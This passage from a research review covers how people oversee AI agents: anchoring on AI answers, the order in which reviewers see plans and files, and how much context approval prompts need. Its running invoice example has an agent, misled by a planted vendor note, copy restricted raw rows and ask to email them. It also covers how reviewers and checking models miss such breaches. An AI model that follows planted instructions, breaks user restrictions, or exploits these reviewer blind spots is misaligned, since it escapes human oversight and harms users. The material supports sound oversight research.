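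Extra time therefore did little by itself, which fits the finding by Röseler and colleagues that time limits did not strengthen numerical anchoring. A warning of low confidence may have helped, although the experiment did not test the warning without the extra time. All the groups had an overall accuracy of 61 to 62 percent, whether or not they had an AI. For people who had one, the AI's errors cancelled out the gains from its correct predictions.

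### When a person takes the algorithm's ranking as the truth

An AI can also narrow the options before a person sees any of them. In *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) model an algorithm that ranks n items and shows the top k to a person, who picks one. The algorithm and the person both make mistakes, and success means picking the best item. Donahue et al. prove that if the person takes the algorithm's ranking as the truth, the pair always does worse than the algorithm alone, however accurate each of them is and however many items the algorithm leaves out.

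To see why, suppose there are three plans, A, B and C, where A is the best, and the algorithm shows its top two. At one level of accuracy in the model, the algorithm ranks A first in 67 percent of cases, so it would choose the best plan that often if it worked alone. It ranks A second in 24 percent of cases and last in 9 percent.

Now add a person who believes that the algorithm's order is correct but applies it with the same degree of error. The model implies that this person chooses the first plan on the list 73 percent of the time and the second 27 percent. A switch to the second plan helps if A is second, and it does harm if A is first:

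- The person rescues a failure in 24% × 27%, or about 7 percent of cases.
- The person spoils a success in 67% × 27%, or about 18 percent of cases.

The pair's success rate is therefore about 55 percent. The person's switches are random departures from a list the person believes, so they contain no information about which plan is better. They do more harm than good because the best plan is more often first than second.

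A person of the same accuracy who ranks the plans independently is more likely to switch away from the top plan when it really is worse. The pair then succeeds 69 percent of the time, slightly more often than either would alone. Donahue and colleagues prove that there is always some gain when the person and the AI are equally accurate and rank the items independently, and the person chooses between two of them.

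The negative result depends on a very strict assumption, that the person ignores essentially everything they know apart from the algorithm's ranking but still makes random errors in following it. Someone who took the first item every time would match the algorithm. The radiologists were nowhere near this extreme, since even the AI-first group rejected 29 percent of the AI's flags. Donahue and colleagues also simulated weaker anchoring with five items, and the pair could still beat both the person and the algorithm if the anchoring was fairly weak or the list was short. In the model, the person also cannot reject every item on the list, which a reviewer of an agent's plans can usually do.

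### Reviewers search where the AI points

An AI's comments can influence where people look, just as a ranking influences which option they choose. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 29 developers, who completed 72 reviews of small programs containing planted faults, such as duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors. The developers started some reviews without an existing review, some with one by ChatGPT (using GPT-4), and the rest with one that listed every planted fault. The researchers had written this last one themselves but presented it as automatic, to imitate a much better AI.

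| Result | No AI review | ChatGPT's review first | Complete review first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted faults in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines with comments, across all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes spent (average) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews included 42 percent of the planted faults on average, and developers who saw them first kept most of the comments. Developers without AI found half of the planted faults. If those who saw ChatGPT's reviews had also found half of the faults it missed, they would have ended up with about 71 percent, assuming those faults were no harder to find than the others. Instead, they ended up with 50 percent. They mostly commented on the lines that ChatGPT had pointed to, while developers without AI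 commented on a wider variety of lines.

*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found that developers who started from ChatGPT's review kept searching for other issues but found fewer of their own than developers who started without one. On average, they kept about seven of ChatGPT's issues and added nearly five, while developers without the AI review found almost eight. The paper's summary, that an AI review pushes reviewers to focus only on the places it mentions, is therefore too strong.

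The extra issues in the ChatGPT group were mostly minor. Two other developers rated the severity of issues from 1 to 3. The planted faults averaged 2.2, other issues that people found without AI averaged 1.8, and other issues that ChatGPT found averaged 1.6. These ratings are rough, because the two raters agreed only modestly. One of ChatGPT's low-severity comments suggested explaining some code that was already fairly clear. One fault it missed made a program convert numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

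The AI reviews also did not save time. Developers spent longer on average with an AI review, even a complete one, although the differences were not statistically significant. They had to read each comment and check it against the code. Their confidence was about the same in all three conditions, so those who started from ChatGPT's review apparently did not notice that they were searching less widely.

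With only 24 reviews in each condition, the experiment's estimates are compatible with ChatGPT's review either halving or doubling the odds that a developer finds a planted fault. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review after the person has finished, but they did not test that order. They also cite an experiment by Spadini and others, in which existing comments helped 85 reviewers find certain kinds of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked. Such comments can help if reviewers learn from them what kind of fault to look for.

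The same narrowing could affect someone reviewing an agent's trace. If an AI summary marks two risky steps in the invoice task, the reviewer may study those and skim the step where the agent copied raw rows.

### The effort of disagreeing

Reviewers who see the AI's answer first must accept or correct it, and correcting usually takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of that extra work with 2,784 people who checked greenhouse gas figures in company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. Half of the participants also had to enter the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect.

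People who had to enter a value made fewer corrections, so they accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent compared with 66, but the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. Beck and colleagues present the drop in corrections as a loss of engagement, yet the extra work mainly made people more willing to accept figures, right or wrong (a criterion shift, in signal detection terms). An approval screen that demands a written reason for every rejection might do the same, which would be a poor trade-off if unsafe approvals are the main concern.

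Two other changes had no clear effect. One was whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong, so people did not seem to form a lasting impression from its early performance. The other was a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Sceptical people accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate, although the researchers measured those attitudes and could not assign them at random.

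People caught 82 percent of misspelt figures but only 31 percent of errors that they had to understand the emissions reporting rules to recognise. An agent's breach of a user's restriction is more like the second kind, since nothing about it looks wrong to someone who doesn't apply the rule.

Designers also can't count on reviewers to catch the largest errors. In *Putting a human in the loop*, people monitored an algorithm's predictions of performance and could adjust them. They changed 64 percent of the predictions with smaller errors but only 60 percent of those with the largest errors, and they made smaller changes to the predictions with the largest errors. In the chess experiments, by contrast, players avoided obvious blunders. A very inaccurate prediction may not look like a blunder to someone who has no estimate of their own.

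### Evidence instead of a verdict

An interface can also show people the evidence an AI has found without showing its answer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, as part of work on amplified oversight (using AI to help people supervise AI). People checked the factual accuracy of AI outputs with the help of an AI assistant. The assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when they saw its explanation, its confidence and its label for the claim. When they saw only search results and evidence, their level of trust in the assistant was more appropriate.

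Explanations may not be a safer form of help, even though they give people something to check. Checking takes effort, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people often take the mere presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that people who receive an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant.

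For the invoice request, this suggests showing the rows of report.csv next to the user's instruction to send only totals, rather than the label "low risk: routine report". The reviewer would still depend on the AI to some extent, because software has to choose which rows and which instruction to show, and a bad choice could hide the fault as effectively as a wrong label.

### What it costs to ask for a judgement first

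Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing, a technique from medicine that interrupts a quick decision to make people think it through. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. In one forcing design, people chose before they saw a simulated AI's suggestion and could then update their choice. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in a third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

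Participants over-relied on the AI significantly less with the forcing designs than with the ordinary ones, but they still accepted some wrong suggestions in cases where they would have done better alone. In Agudo and colleagues' account of the experiment, people who chose before seeing the AI's suggestion performed better when the AI was wrong than people who saw the suggestion first.

Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more on average, so such designs may least help the reviewers who are most inclined to approve without thinking.

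Radiologists in the human-first group also rated the AI less favourably. On a seven-point scale for how much it sped them up, they gave it an average of 2.5, compared with 4.2 in the AI-first group. The extra step felt slower, but both groups spent about 190 seconds on each image. Times varied a lot between people, so the study could have missed a small delay. The AI-first order also had a benefit that accuracy figures don't measure. When radiologists in that group identified a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 22 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent in the human-first group.

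The remedy must be adapted for agents. A reviewer can easily judge a command before seeing an AI model's risk rating, but cannot judge the agent's own proposal before seeing it. Reviewers could instead be required to state the standard they will apply before they see the proposal. For example, they could state what the auditor is allowed to receive before the request to send report.csv appears. This would be tedious for every action and probably makes sense only for those that could do serious harm.

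For many other decisions, accepting the AI's answer is the better policy. The radiologists' results allow a rough calculation of when. On the clearer findings, showing the AI's answer first raised accuracy by 2 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4 points when the AI was wrong. If a is the share of cases the AI gets right, showing its answer first improves overall accuracy when 2a > 4(1 − a), so the AI must be right more than two thirds of the time. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the condition becomes 2a > 40(1 − a), and the AI must be right more than 95 percent of the time. These thresholds are too uncertain to serve as rules because the margins of error are wide, but they show how much the better order depends on the harm done by each kind of mistake.

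A human check can reduce accuracy even when the reviewer is independent and nearly as good as the AI. In the three-plan version of Donahue and colleagues' model, an algorithm that would find the best plan 71 percent of the time gains nothing from a person who would find it 67 percent of the time. The benefit is greater when the person is more accurate than the algorithm.

Designers can also vary the policy from case to case. Jain and colleagues found that combining AI and human ratings according to the AI's confidence gave better results than using either alone. Reviewers could then focus on the cases where the AI is unsure. This depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong, which may not hold under attack. In the invoice task, a checking model that reads the planted vendor's note could also be misled and rate the action as safe with high confidence.

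## Does it matter which plan or step a reviewer sees first?

The order probably matters, but no published experiment appears to have randomised the order of an AI agent's plans and measured how well people check each one. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) comes close. Its participants rated their trust in plans from four AI planners, and the researchers randomised the order of the planners to cancel out any effect of order rather than to measure it.

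*SciΠvot* (2026), a benchmark of research judgement, has AI models choose between two candidate plans, shown in both orders. When the models saw only the plans, without the project's records, Anthropic's Opus chose the reference plan 44 percent of the time if it came first and 74 percent if it came second. xAI's Grok leaned the other way, choosing it 62 percent of the time if it came first and 46 percent if it came second. These results are relevant to products in which a second AI model reviews an agent's work, but they are a poor guide to how people judge plans, since even the models differ in which position they favour.

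The evidence about people comes from related tasks and seems to conflict. People who review code tend to find more faults in the file they see first, but people who receive a plan from an agent usually trust it, whether or not it has a fault.

### The first and last files in a code review

Code review tools such as GitHub list changed files alphabetically, so a file's name usually determines when a reviewer reaches it. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examined 219,476 pull requests (sets of proposed code changes) from 138 popular Java projects. People had commented on 26,685 of them. Files nearer the end of the list received fewer comments, with a rank correlation of −0.20 between position and number of comments. The correlation was −0.15 for comments on the first version of each change alone.

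Later files may receive fewer comments partly because of what kind of files they are. Test files, for example, tend to come late in the alphabet and attract few comments. But the pattern remained in a statistical model that accounted for test files, the size of the changes and the number of commenters. In that model, the odds of receiving any comment are roughly a quarter lower for the last file in a five-file change than for the first.

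A comment does not necessarily catch a fault, so Fregnan and colleagues also ran an experiment. They asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change of five short files. They planted one fault in the first file and another in the last, and swapped those two files at random. The reviewers did not know about the faults. In one file, the documentation listed a 10 percent discount for customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code left out level 2. In the other, a missing "break" statement made the program apply an extra shipping charge to orders from the United Kingdom.

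| Fault | Reviewers who found it in the first file | Reviewers who found it in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" statement | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The paper describes the first result as 64 percent lower odds of finding the fault in the last file. Odds are the number of people who found it divided by the number who did not, and they fell from 34/22 to 18/32. The chance of finding it fell from 61 percent to 36 percent, a relative drop of about 41 percent.

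The result for the "break" statement was not statistically significant. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that many programmers recognise a missing "break" on sight, while to find the discount fault they have to read the documentation, understand the code and notice that the two disagree. If that is right, position should matter for the invoice task in earlier sections, because its reviewer has to compare report.csv with the user's instruction to send only totals. But the two results in the table are statistically compatible. Reliably detecting a real difference of nine points, like the one for the "break" statement, would take more than 450 people in each group.

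Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, which suggests that they gave the last file less attention. Yet 73 percent said that file order had not affected whether they found the discount fault. Reviewers can't tell from a single review what they would have noticed in a different order, so their own opinions are weak evidence of whether order matters.

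Fregnan and colleagues counted the planted faults that reviewers found, but not the harmless code that they wrongly criticised. So the experiment also leaves open whether reviewers became worse at telling good code from bad as they went on (lower sensitivity) or just less inclined to comment (a shift in criterion).

Evidence that file order affects the quality of real software is much weaker. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, analysed 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. They treated a file as having a hidden bug if the next pull request that changed it contained a bug fix. By this measure, 56.7 percent of files in first position had a hidden bug, compared with 61.5 percent in thirtieth position. The correlation between position and bugs was only 0.02.

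Even this small difference may have little to do with position. Only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file, so the comparison mixes the effects of position and size. The bug rate varied far more with size, from over 60 percent in pull requests with two or three files to 35 percent in those with ten. The measure is also crude, because it labels more than half of the files as buggy.

A more useful finding from Rahman and colleagues is that each additional file in a change reduced the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7 percent. At that rate, a file in a ten-file change has about half the odds of receiving a comment that a file in a two-file change has. Reviewers may similarly give less attention to each step when a plan is long.

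Fregnan and colleagues suggest that tools could show the most critical files first, or warn reviewers where to start. For an agent's plan or trace, that would mean putting the most dangerous steps at the top. How well this works depends on how accurately the software estimates the danger. In the invoice task, a program that looks for risky commands would probably put the email first and leave the step that copied raw rows near the bottom.

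### First impressions of an AI system

The order in which a reviewer sees an agent's successes and failures over days or weeks may also matter. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems* (2021), Nourani and colleagues showed some users an AI system's strengths first and others its weaknesses first. According to *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, those who saw the strengths first were more prone to automation bias and made significantly more errors. Those who saw the weaknesses first relied more on themselves and made fewer errors, but they underestimated the system.

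*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) reports that the strengths-first group tended to form a more accurate idea of how the system behaved but still relied on it too much, so misunderstanding alone does not explain their overreliance. Explanations seem to offer limited protection. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), by Nourani's group, describes related work in which the order in which people saw accurate and mistaken outputs affected their understanding and performance more than explanations did.

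Other studies have not found such effects. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* cites a 2020 study that used a more interactive design and found no significant effect of order. Beck and colleagues also saw no clear effect of the AI's early performance. Expertise may also matter. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), also from Nourani's group, notes that their earlier work on first impressions had not accounted for expertise.

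A system's first outputs are evidence about its reliability, so an early impression is partly justified. It becomes a bias if people give those outputs more weight than later ones. Two reviewers who have seen the same twenty successes and five failures should form the same opinion of the agent, whatever the order. If the order does change their opinions, a company that introduces an agent with a series of easy tasks may encourage over-reliance, while one that shows its failures first may discourage people from using it even where it works well.

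### When a person receives the agent's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the largest of these studies to use an actual agent. Its 248 online participants each worked through six everyday tasks in a simulated environment: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting an alarm, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than current ones. The agent wrote a plan, then turned each main step into one action.

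The researchers divided participants into four groups. One could change the plan, one the actions, one both and one neither. People who could change the plan could edit, add, delete or split steps. People who could change the actions saw each one before the agent carried it out, and could approve it, send the agent feedback or specify a different action. They could also ask the agent to try again if they disliked the result, but they could not return to the plan.

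Three of the agent's plans were correct and three were flawed. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Everyone in the two groups that could not edit plans judged the same six, so their answers can be compared directly. Averaged across tasks, these participants trusted 87 percent of both the correct and the flawed plans, so by this measure their sensitivity to the difference was zero.

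That result exaggerates how badly people judged the plans, because a flawed plan did not always fail. The researchers gave the credit card plan three points out of five, but the agent still completed the task correctly 78 percent of the time when nobody intervened, so a participant who trusted that plan was usually right about the outcome. The plan for the Japan trip received full marks, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not fit the request. The three flawed plans were also all for the tasks that people considered riskier, so the study cannot separate the effect of a poor plan from that of risk.

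Letting people intervene helped in some tasks and did harm in others. The table shows how often the final result was correct.

| Task | No changes allowed | Could change actions | Could change the plan | Could change both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarm (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
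| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

In the currency task, the user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both into one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped a transaction. Participants who could edit the plan could fix this by splitting the step, but few did, even though a tutorial had explained the rule. Those who could change only the actions never succeeded, because they could not add the missing step. The first plan therefore limited what a reviewer could repair later.

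The correct plans for the alarm, flights and trip all began with five points out of five, so editing could not raise their scores. After people edited them, their average scores were between 4.3 and 4.8. Across all the tasks, participants deleted steps 394 times and added them 183 times. This may be another reason why editing did not help more, since deleting steps cannot repair a plan that lacks one.

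Control over the actions was more useful for the trip to Japan, where reviewers could see the unsuitable itinerary before accepting it, but more than three quarters of these attempts still failed. The averages for the four groups did not differ significantly. Taking part in either stage also made the work more demanding and lowered people's confidence in that stage.

He and colleagues think that the flawed plans misled people because they looked plausible, being well organised and covering most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote that they mostly left the default plans alone because "they looked fine". Chess players fixate on familiar solutions in a similar way. However, the researchers did not vary how plausible the plans looked, and no participant wrote a plan before seeing the agent's or chose between several. The study shows that people readily accept an agent's first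 proposal, but it does not show whether they do so because it comes first.

### Do alternatives loosen the hold of the first plan?

An agent often has to make choices the user never specified. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif et al., 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and 6 adults. The teacher checks the agent's steps against the aquarium's website and approves the purchase. But the agent has assumed all the children live in the state, so the teacher has to pay a surcharge on arrival. The record of the agent's work was accurate, but it did not draw attention to the other prices the agent could have chosen.

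Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose displays that show these alternative paths after the agent has finished. They tested the idea on 48 people who knew some statistics but were not expert analysts. Each participant considered whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and whether the size of a group of capuchin monkeys affects its chance of winning a fight. Each question had nine defensible analyses, which differed in choices such as the statistical model and the factors it controlled for. The estimated effect could be positive or negative depending on the analysis.

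For one question, participants saw a single analysis, which was always the one with the highest or lowest result. For the other, half of them saw all nine analyses and half saw three (the highest, the lowest and the median). Participants marked their estimate on a scale before and after seeing the results. The researchers then calculated how much weight a person gave to an extreme result:

weight = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (AI's result − initial estimate)

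If a person starts at 2, sees a result of 10 and moves to 6, the weight is 4/8, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means they ignored the result, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. For people who saw several analyses, the formula uses the extreme result they moved towards. The table shows how seeing several analyses rather than one changed the outcome.

| Measure | Average change | Credible interval |
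|---|---|---|
| Weight given to an extreme result | −0.28 | −0.41 to −0.15 |
| Distance between final estimate and median result (standardised) | −0.95 | −1.78 to −0.10 |
| Time spent on the results | +138 seconds | +103 to +173 |
| Mental load from the complexity of the task (scale of 1 to 9) | +0.67 | +0.24 to +1.09 |
| Mental load from the presentation (scale of 1 to 9) | +0.41 | +0.01 to +0.80 |
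| Productive mental effort (scale of 1 to 9) | +0.18 | −0.15 to +0.51 |

Seeing alternative analyses clearly reduced people's reliance on an extreme result, but it also added more than two minutes to the task and made it feel harder. About two thirds of participants preferred the display with several analyses. Some said it made them think more for themselves, while others treated the median as the answer or searched for the one correct analysis.

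Showing nine analyses instead of three had no clear further benefit. The average weight on an extreme result fell by another 0.08, but the interval ran from a fall of 0.25 to a rise of 0.10. Three well-chosen alternatives may be enough, but each of these groups had only 24 people, so the study could have missed a worthwhile difference.

Participants seldom thought of alternatives on their own. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six named a specific factor or model the analysis could have used. Another ten suggested changing the factors or models without saying how. A reviewer who sees only an agent's chosen path may also struggle to think of alternatives, even when asked on screen for comments.

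People who see all nine results can tell which is the most extreme, so giving it less weight is a sensible use of information that people who see only that result lack. The findings therefore do not show that alternatives reduce anchoring itself. The study also cannot show whether the first alternative had a special influence, because the display always sorted the results from lowest to highest. Finally, the comparison used an extreme result, which made the benefit of alternatives larger than it would be when an agent's single result is typical.

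The alternatives came from a benchmark that expert analysts helped build, and an agent ran each one. An agent left to find its own alternatives might miss important choices or include unreasonable ones. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not measure how much computation the runs used. Nine separate runs could use about nine times as much as one, although runs that share their early steps would use less. The researchers also warn about the extra cost of creating alternatives for purchases and other actions that users cannot reverse.

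In the invoice task, an agent could safely prepare several versions of the report before sending anything. If one contained totals and another contained raw rows, the reviewer would see a choice that a single file name hides. But if every run read the attacker's planted note, all the versions might contain raw rows, and their agreement would give the reviewer false confidence.

### What people like in a plan

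Position is only one reason for preferring a plan. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies other reasons, in situations where an agent has already caused harm. In one example, an agent installs a software update that attackers have tampered with, and the computer joins a network of hijacked machines. A quick plan would disconnect the computer and stop the malicious program, while a thorough one would erase the disk, reinstall the system, change all the passwords and check other machines.

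Li and colleagues first asked 20 people with programming skills to compare pairs of recovery plans and explain their choices. From the explanations they drew up eight features:

- how completely the plan deals with the harm
- how closely it focuses on the main problem
- how likely it is to work
- how quickly someone can carry it out
- how well it prevents the problem from recurring
- how well it avoids new harm
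- how well it keeps people informed
- how far it respects the user's choices

A larger group of 230 people then rated 1,130 pairs of plans on these features and chose the better plan in each pair. They tended to favour fast, narrowly targeted plans, even when those plans were less thorough and did less to prevent problems in the long term. Their priorities also varied with the situation. For example, keeping people informed and respecting their choices mattered more when the scenario concerned mental health support.

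This preference could be risky when people review plans in advance. In the invoice task, a plan that checks the contents of report.csv before sending it is slower and less focused than one that doesn't. But speed matters more when harm is already spreading, so people may be more patient with a plan for routine work. The ratings also may not fully explain people's choices, because the same people rated the features and chose the plan, and someone who already liked a plan may have rated it more generously.

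Two people independently judged 130 of the pairs and often disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.15, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each person chose the two plans equally often, this would mean they agreed on about 58 percent of the pairs. When preferences are this weak or varied, even a small effect of the order of the plans could decide many choices, although the study did not test that.

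Li and colleagues used the judgements to train a model that re-ranks an agent's recovery plans. In human evaluations, the resulting recoveries scored 120 Elo points higher than the original agent's, equivalent to winning about two comparisons in three. A product could use such a model to list the most appealing plan first. Its developers would then have to randomise the order for some users to measure the effect of position, because in ordinary usage the first plan would be popular wherever it appeared.

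### Three explanations of a first-position effect

If people treat the first plan differently, one possible reason is anchoring, where they judge the next plan by how much it differs from the first. They may also read less closely as their attention or working memory runs low. Or they may reasonably infer that the agent recommends the first option.

For code review, fading attention is the most natural explanation. Reviewers had the last file on screen for less time, and because the files were in alphabetical order, they had no reason to think anyone recommended the first one. Anchoring is also less relevant, because the files are parts of one change rather than competing answers.

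Fading attention is a weaker explanation for the results of *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries and user reviews. An AI summary had more influence on people's attitudes and purchase intentions when it came before the user reviews than when it came after them. The user reviews had the same influence in either position, but they should have had less when they came second if people had simply read the second item less carefully. The paper interprets the result as anchoring on the summary, though people may also assume that a website endorses whatever it puts at the top. The comparison between the two sources was exploratory, so it needs to be replicated.

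Reviewers have some reason to assume that an agent puts its best idea first. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents proposed five experiments and then ranked them. An agent's top choice was the experiment it had written first in 47 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. The study's auditors valued the agent's top choice most in 38 percent of cases, and the experiment it wrote first about as often. A reviewer with no other information would therefore do better picking the first proposal than picking at random.

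It would still be a poor rule for a reviewer who could compare all five, because the auditors usually valued one of the other experiments more. The first proposals also tended to be more obvious, with 61 percent appearing on a list of obvious follow-ups, compared with 35 percent of the fifth proposals. If agents plan other kinds of work in the same way, their first plan will often be familiar, and familiar plans are the most likely to keep people from looking for something better.

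The explanations make different predictions about a fault in the first plan. If attention fades, reviewers should be more likely to find a fault there than in the second plan, as they were in the code review experiment. If they anchor on the first plan or assume that the agent recommends it, they should be more likely to let the fault pass. To test this, researchers could plant a fault in one of two plans and randomise the order in which reviewers see them. They could then add the changes in this table, where "the effect" is any difference in results between the first and second positions.

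| Change to the experiment | Anchoring predicts | Fading attention predicts | Inferred recommendation predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers say that the order is random | The effect mostly remains | The effect remains | The effect disappears |
| Reviewers spend equal time on each plan and show that they understood it | The effect remains | The effect shrinks or disappears | The effect remains |
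| The screen says that the agent prefers the second plan | The first plan keeps some of its pull | Faults in the second plan are still harder to find | The second plan gains the advantage |

No single row would be enough to explain the order effect. Telling reviewers that the order is random might also weaken anchoring, because numerical anchors have less influence when they are less informative. The result would clearly favour the explanation that reviewers infer a recommendation from the order only if the effect disappeared completely. Reviewers would also need to answer questions about each plan, because equal reading time does not guarantee equal attention.

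The experiment should measure approvals of faulty and sound plans separately for each position. Otherwise, opposite effects could cancel out. For example, if reviewers caught 15 more faults in every hundred because they read the first plan more carefully, but missed 15 more because of anchoring, the order would seem not to matter. The two plans should also be equally fast and focused, since people may prefer those qualities wherever the plan appears.

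The remedy depends on why order affects reviewers. If they anchor on the first proposal, they could state their standard before seeing any. If their attention fades, they need shorter lists, breaks or the most dangerous steps at the top. If they infer a recommendation from the order, the screen can show whether the order reflects the agent's preference. This would also help on dashboards that label two options Plan A and Plan B.

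## How much context does a reviewer need to catch a harmful action?

A reviewer needs to know what the user has prohibited, exactly what the agent is about to do, and which earlier steps are relevant to it. In an experiment with agent approval prompts, people who saw more of this context approved fewer forbidden actions. But other studies have found that extra information can make people worse at noticing mistakes, because the important fact is harder to find or because they focus on something else on the screen.

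### Why the last step can look harmless

The invoice task from Hossain and colleagues shows why a reviewer sometimes needs to see more than the pending action. The auditor is allowed to receive only summary totals, but the agent copies raw rows into report.csv. Nothing leaves the company at that step. The later request to send the file breaks the restriction only because the file contains those rows. If the agent had written totals to the file instead, it would have made the same request, and the reviewer should have approved it.

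The reviewer therefore needs both the restriction and the history. Knowing the restriction alone doesn't tell the reviewer what is in the file. The history shows that raw rows are about to go to the auditor, but auditors often receive raw records, so a reviewer who doesn't know the restriction has no obvious reason to object. For a local violation, such as a payment to a prohibited supplier, the restriction and the supplier's name are enough.

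Even a complete history sometimes does not show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, most of them about coding agents. In 31 of the reports, one cause was an approval prompt that showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. An ordinary command to build a program can also run a malicious component that reads the user's private login key. In both cases the reviewer sees the exact command, and the agent may have no more information about its effects than the reviewer does.

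Zhong and colleagues built a file system that addresses this problem by showing effects instead of commands. It keeps an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them, and it prompts the user before a program reads a sensitive file such as a login key. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, it held back every change for review. The test did not measure whether people would recognise the harmful changes, and a file system cannot hold back an email in the same way. The 290 reports also can't show how often prompts fail, because people rarely report a prompt that worked.

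### One request on four screens

Hossain and colleagues tested how much context helps by assigning 80 unpaid volunteers to four displays, with 20 people per display. After two practice cases, each person judged 12 requests from an agent, six harmless and six forbidden, for a total of 960 decisions. The agent handled email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing, and some of its tasks had as many as 12 steps.

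| Display | What it shows | In the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | A brief account of the action | The agent wants to send a report to the auditor |
| Exact arguments | Also the precise details of the action | The email tool, report.csv and the auditor's address |
| Full log | Also the user's instructions and every recorded step, in order of time | The restriction, and a line somewhere in the log about selecting raw rows |
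| Consequence display | The same facts as the full log, reorganised | The restriction at the top, and a sentence above the buttons that connects the raw rows to the email |

From that sentence, the reviewer learns that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would transfer it to the auditor. The consequence display also highlights the two steps the sentence is based on, which the reviewer can open and check. Hossain and colleagues left out any verdict, such as calling the action a violation, so that the display would contain only facts from the log.

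In the results table, comprehension is the share of questions about the request that people answered correctly, and workload is a questionnaire score from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Short description | Exact arguments | Full log | Consequence display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe approval rate | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate approval rate | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.77 |
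| Criterion (c) | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Comprehension | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

The values of d' and c follow from the pooled approval counts. With the consequence display, for example, people rejected 91 of 120 forbidden requests and 17 of 120 harmless ones. H is therefore 0.758 and F is 0.142, which gives:

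d' = 0.70 − (−1.07) = 1.77

c = −(0.70 − 1.07) / 2 = 0.19

Reviewers who saw more context were better at telling forbidden requests from harmless ones, and were also more likely to reject requests overall. A rough calculation separates these effects. If people who saw the short description had rejected harmless requests as often as people who saw the consequence display, but their discrimination had stayed the same (d' of 1.26), they would still have approved about 43 percent of the forbidden requests. By this estimate, greater caution accounts for about 12 points of the 31-point fall in unsafe approvals, and better discrimination for the other 19.

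Those shares are uncertain because people rejected few harmless requests, 10 with the short description and 17 with the consequence display. Even if the decisions were independent, the 95 percent interval for the rise in d' between these two displays would run from just below 0 to about 1.1. The real uncertainty is probably greater because each person made 12 decisions.

The d' of 1.26 for the short description is also surprisingly high, since the invoice case suggests that the description should have given people almost no basis for spotting forbidden requests. Hossain and colleagues report 120 forbidden requests for each of the two fullest displays, and 80 of those were cumulative violations. If the mix was the same for the short description, and cumulative violations had looked just like harmless requests, people would have approved about 73 cumulative violations alone. They approved only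 66 forbidden requests of any kind. Some of the cumulative violations probably looked suspicious even in a brief description, which may have made them easier to catch than the invoice request.

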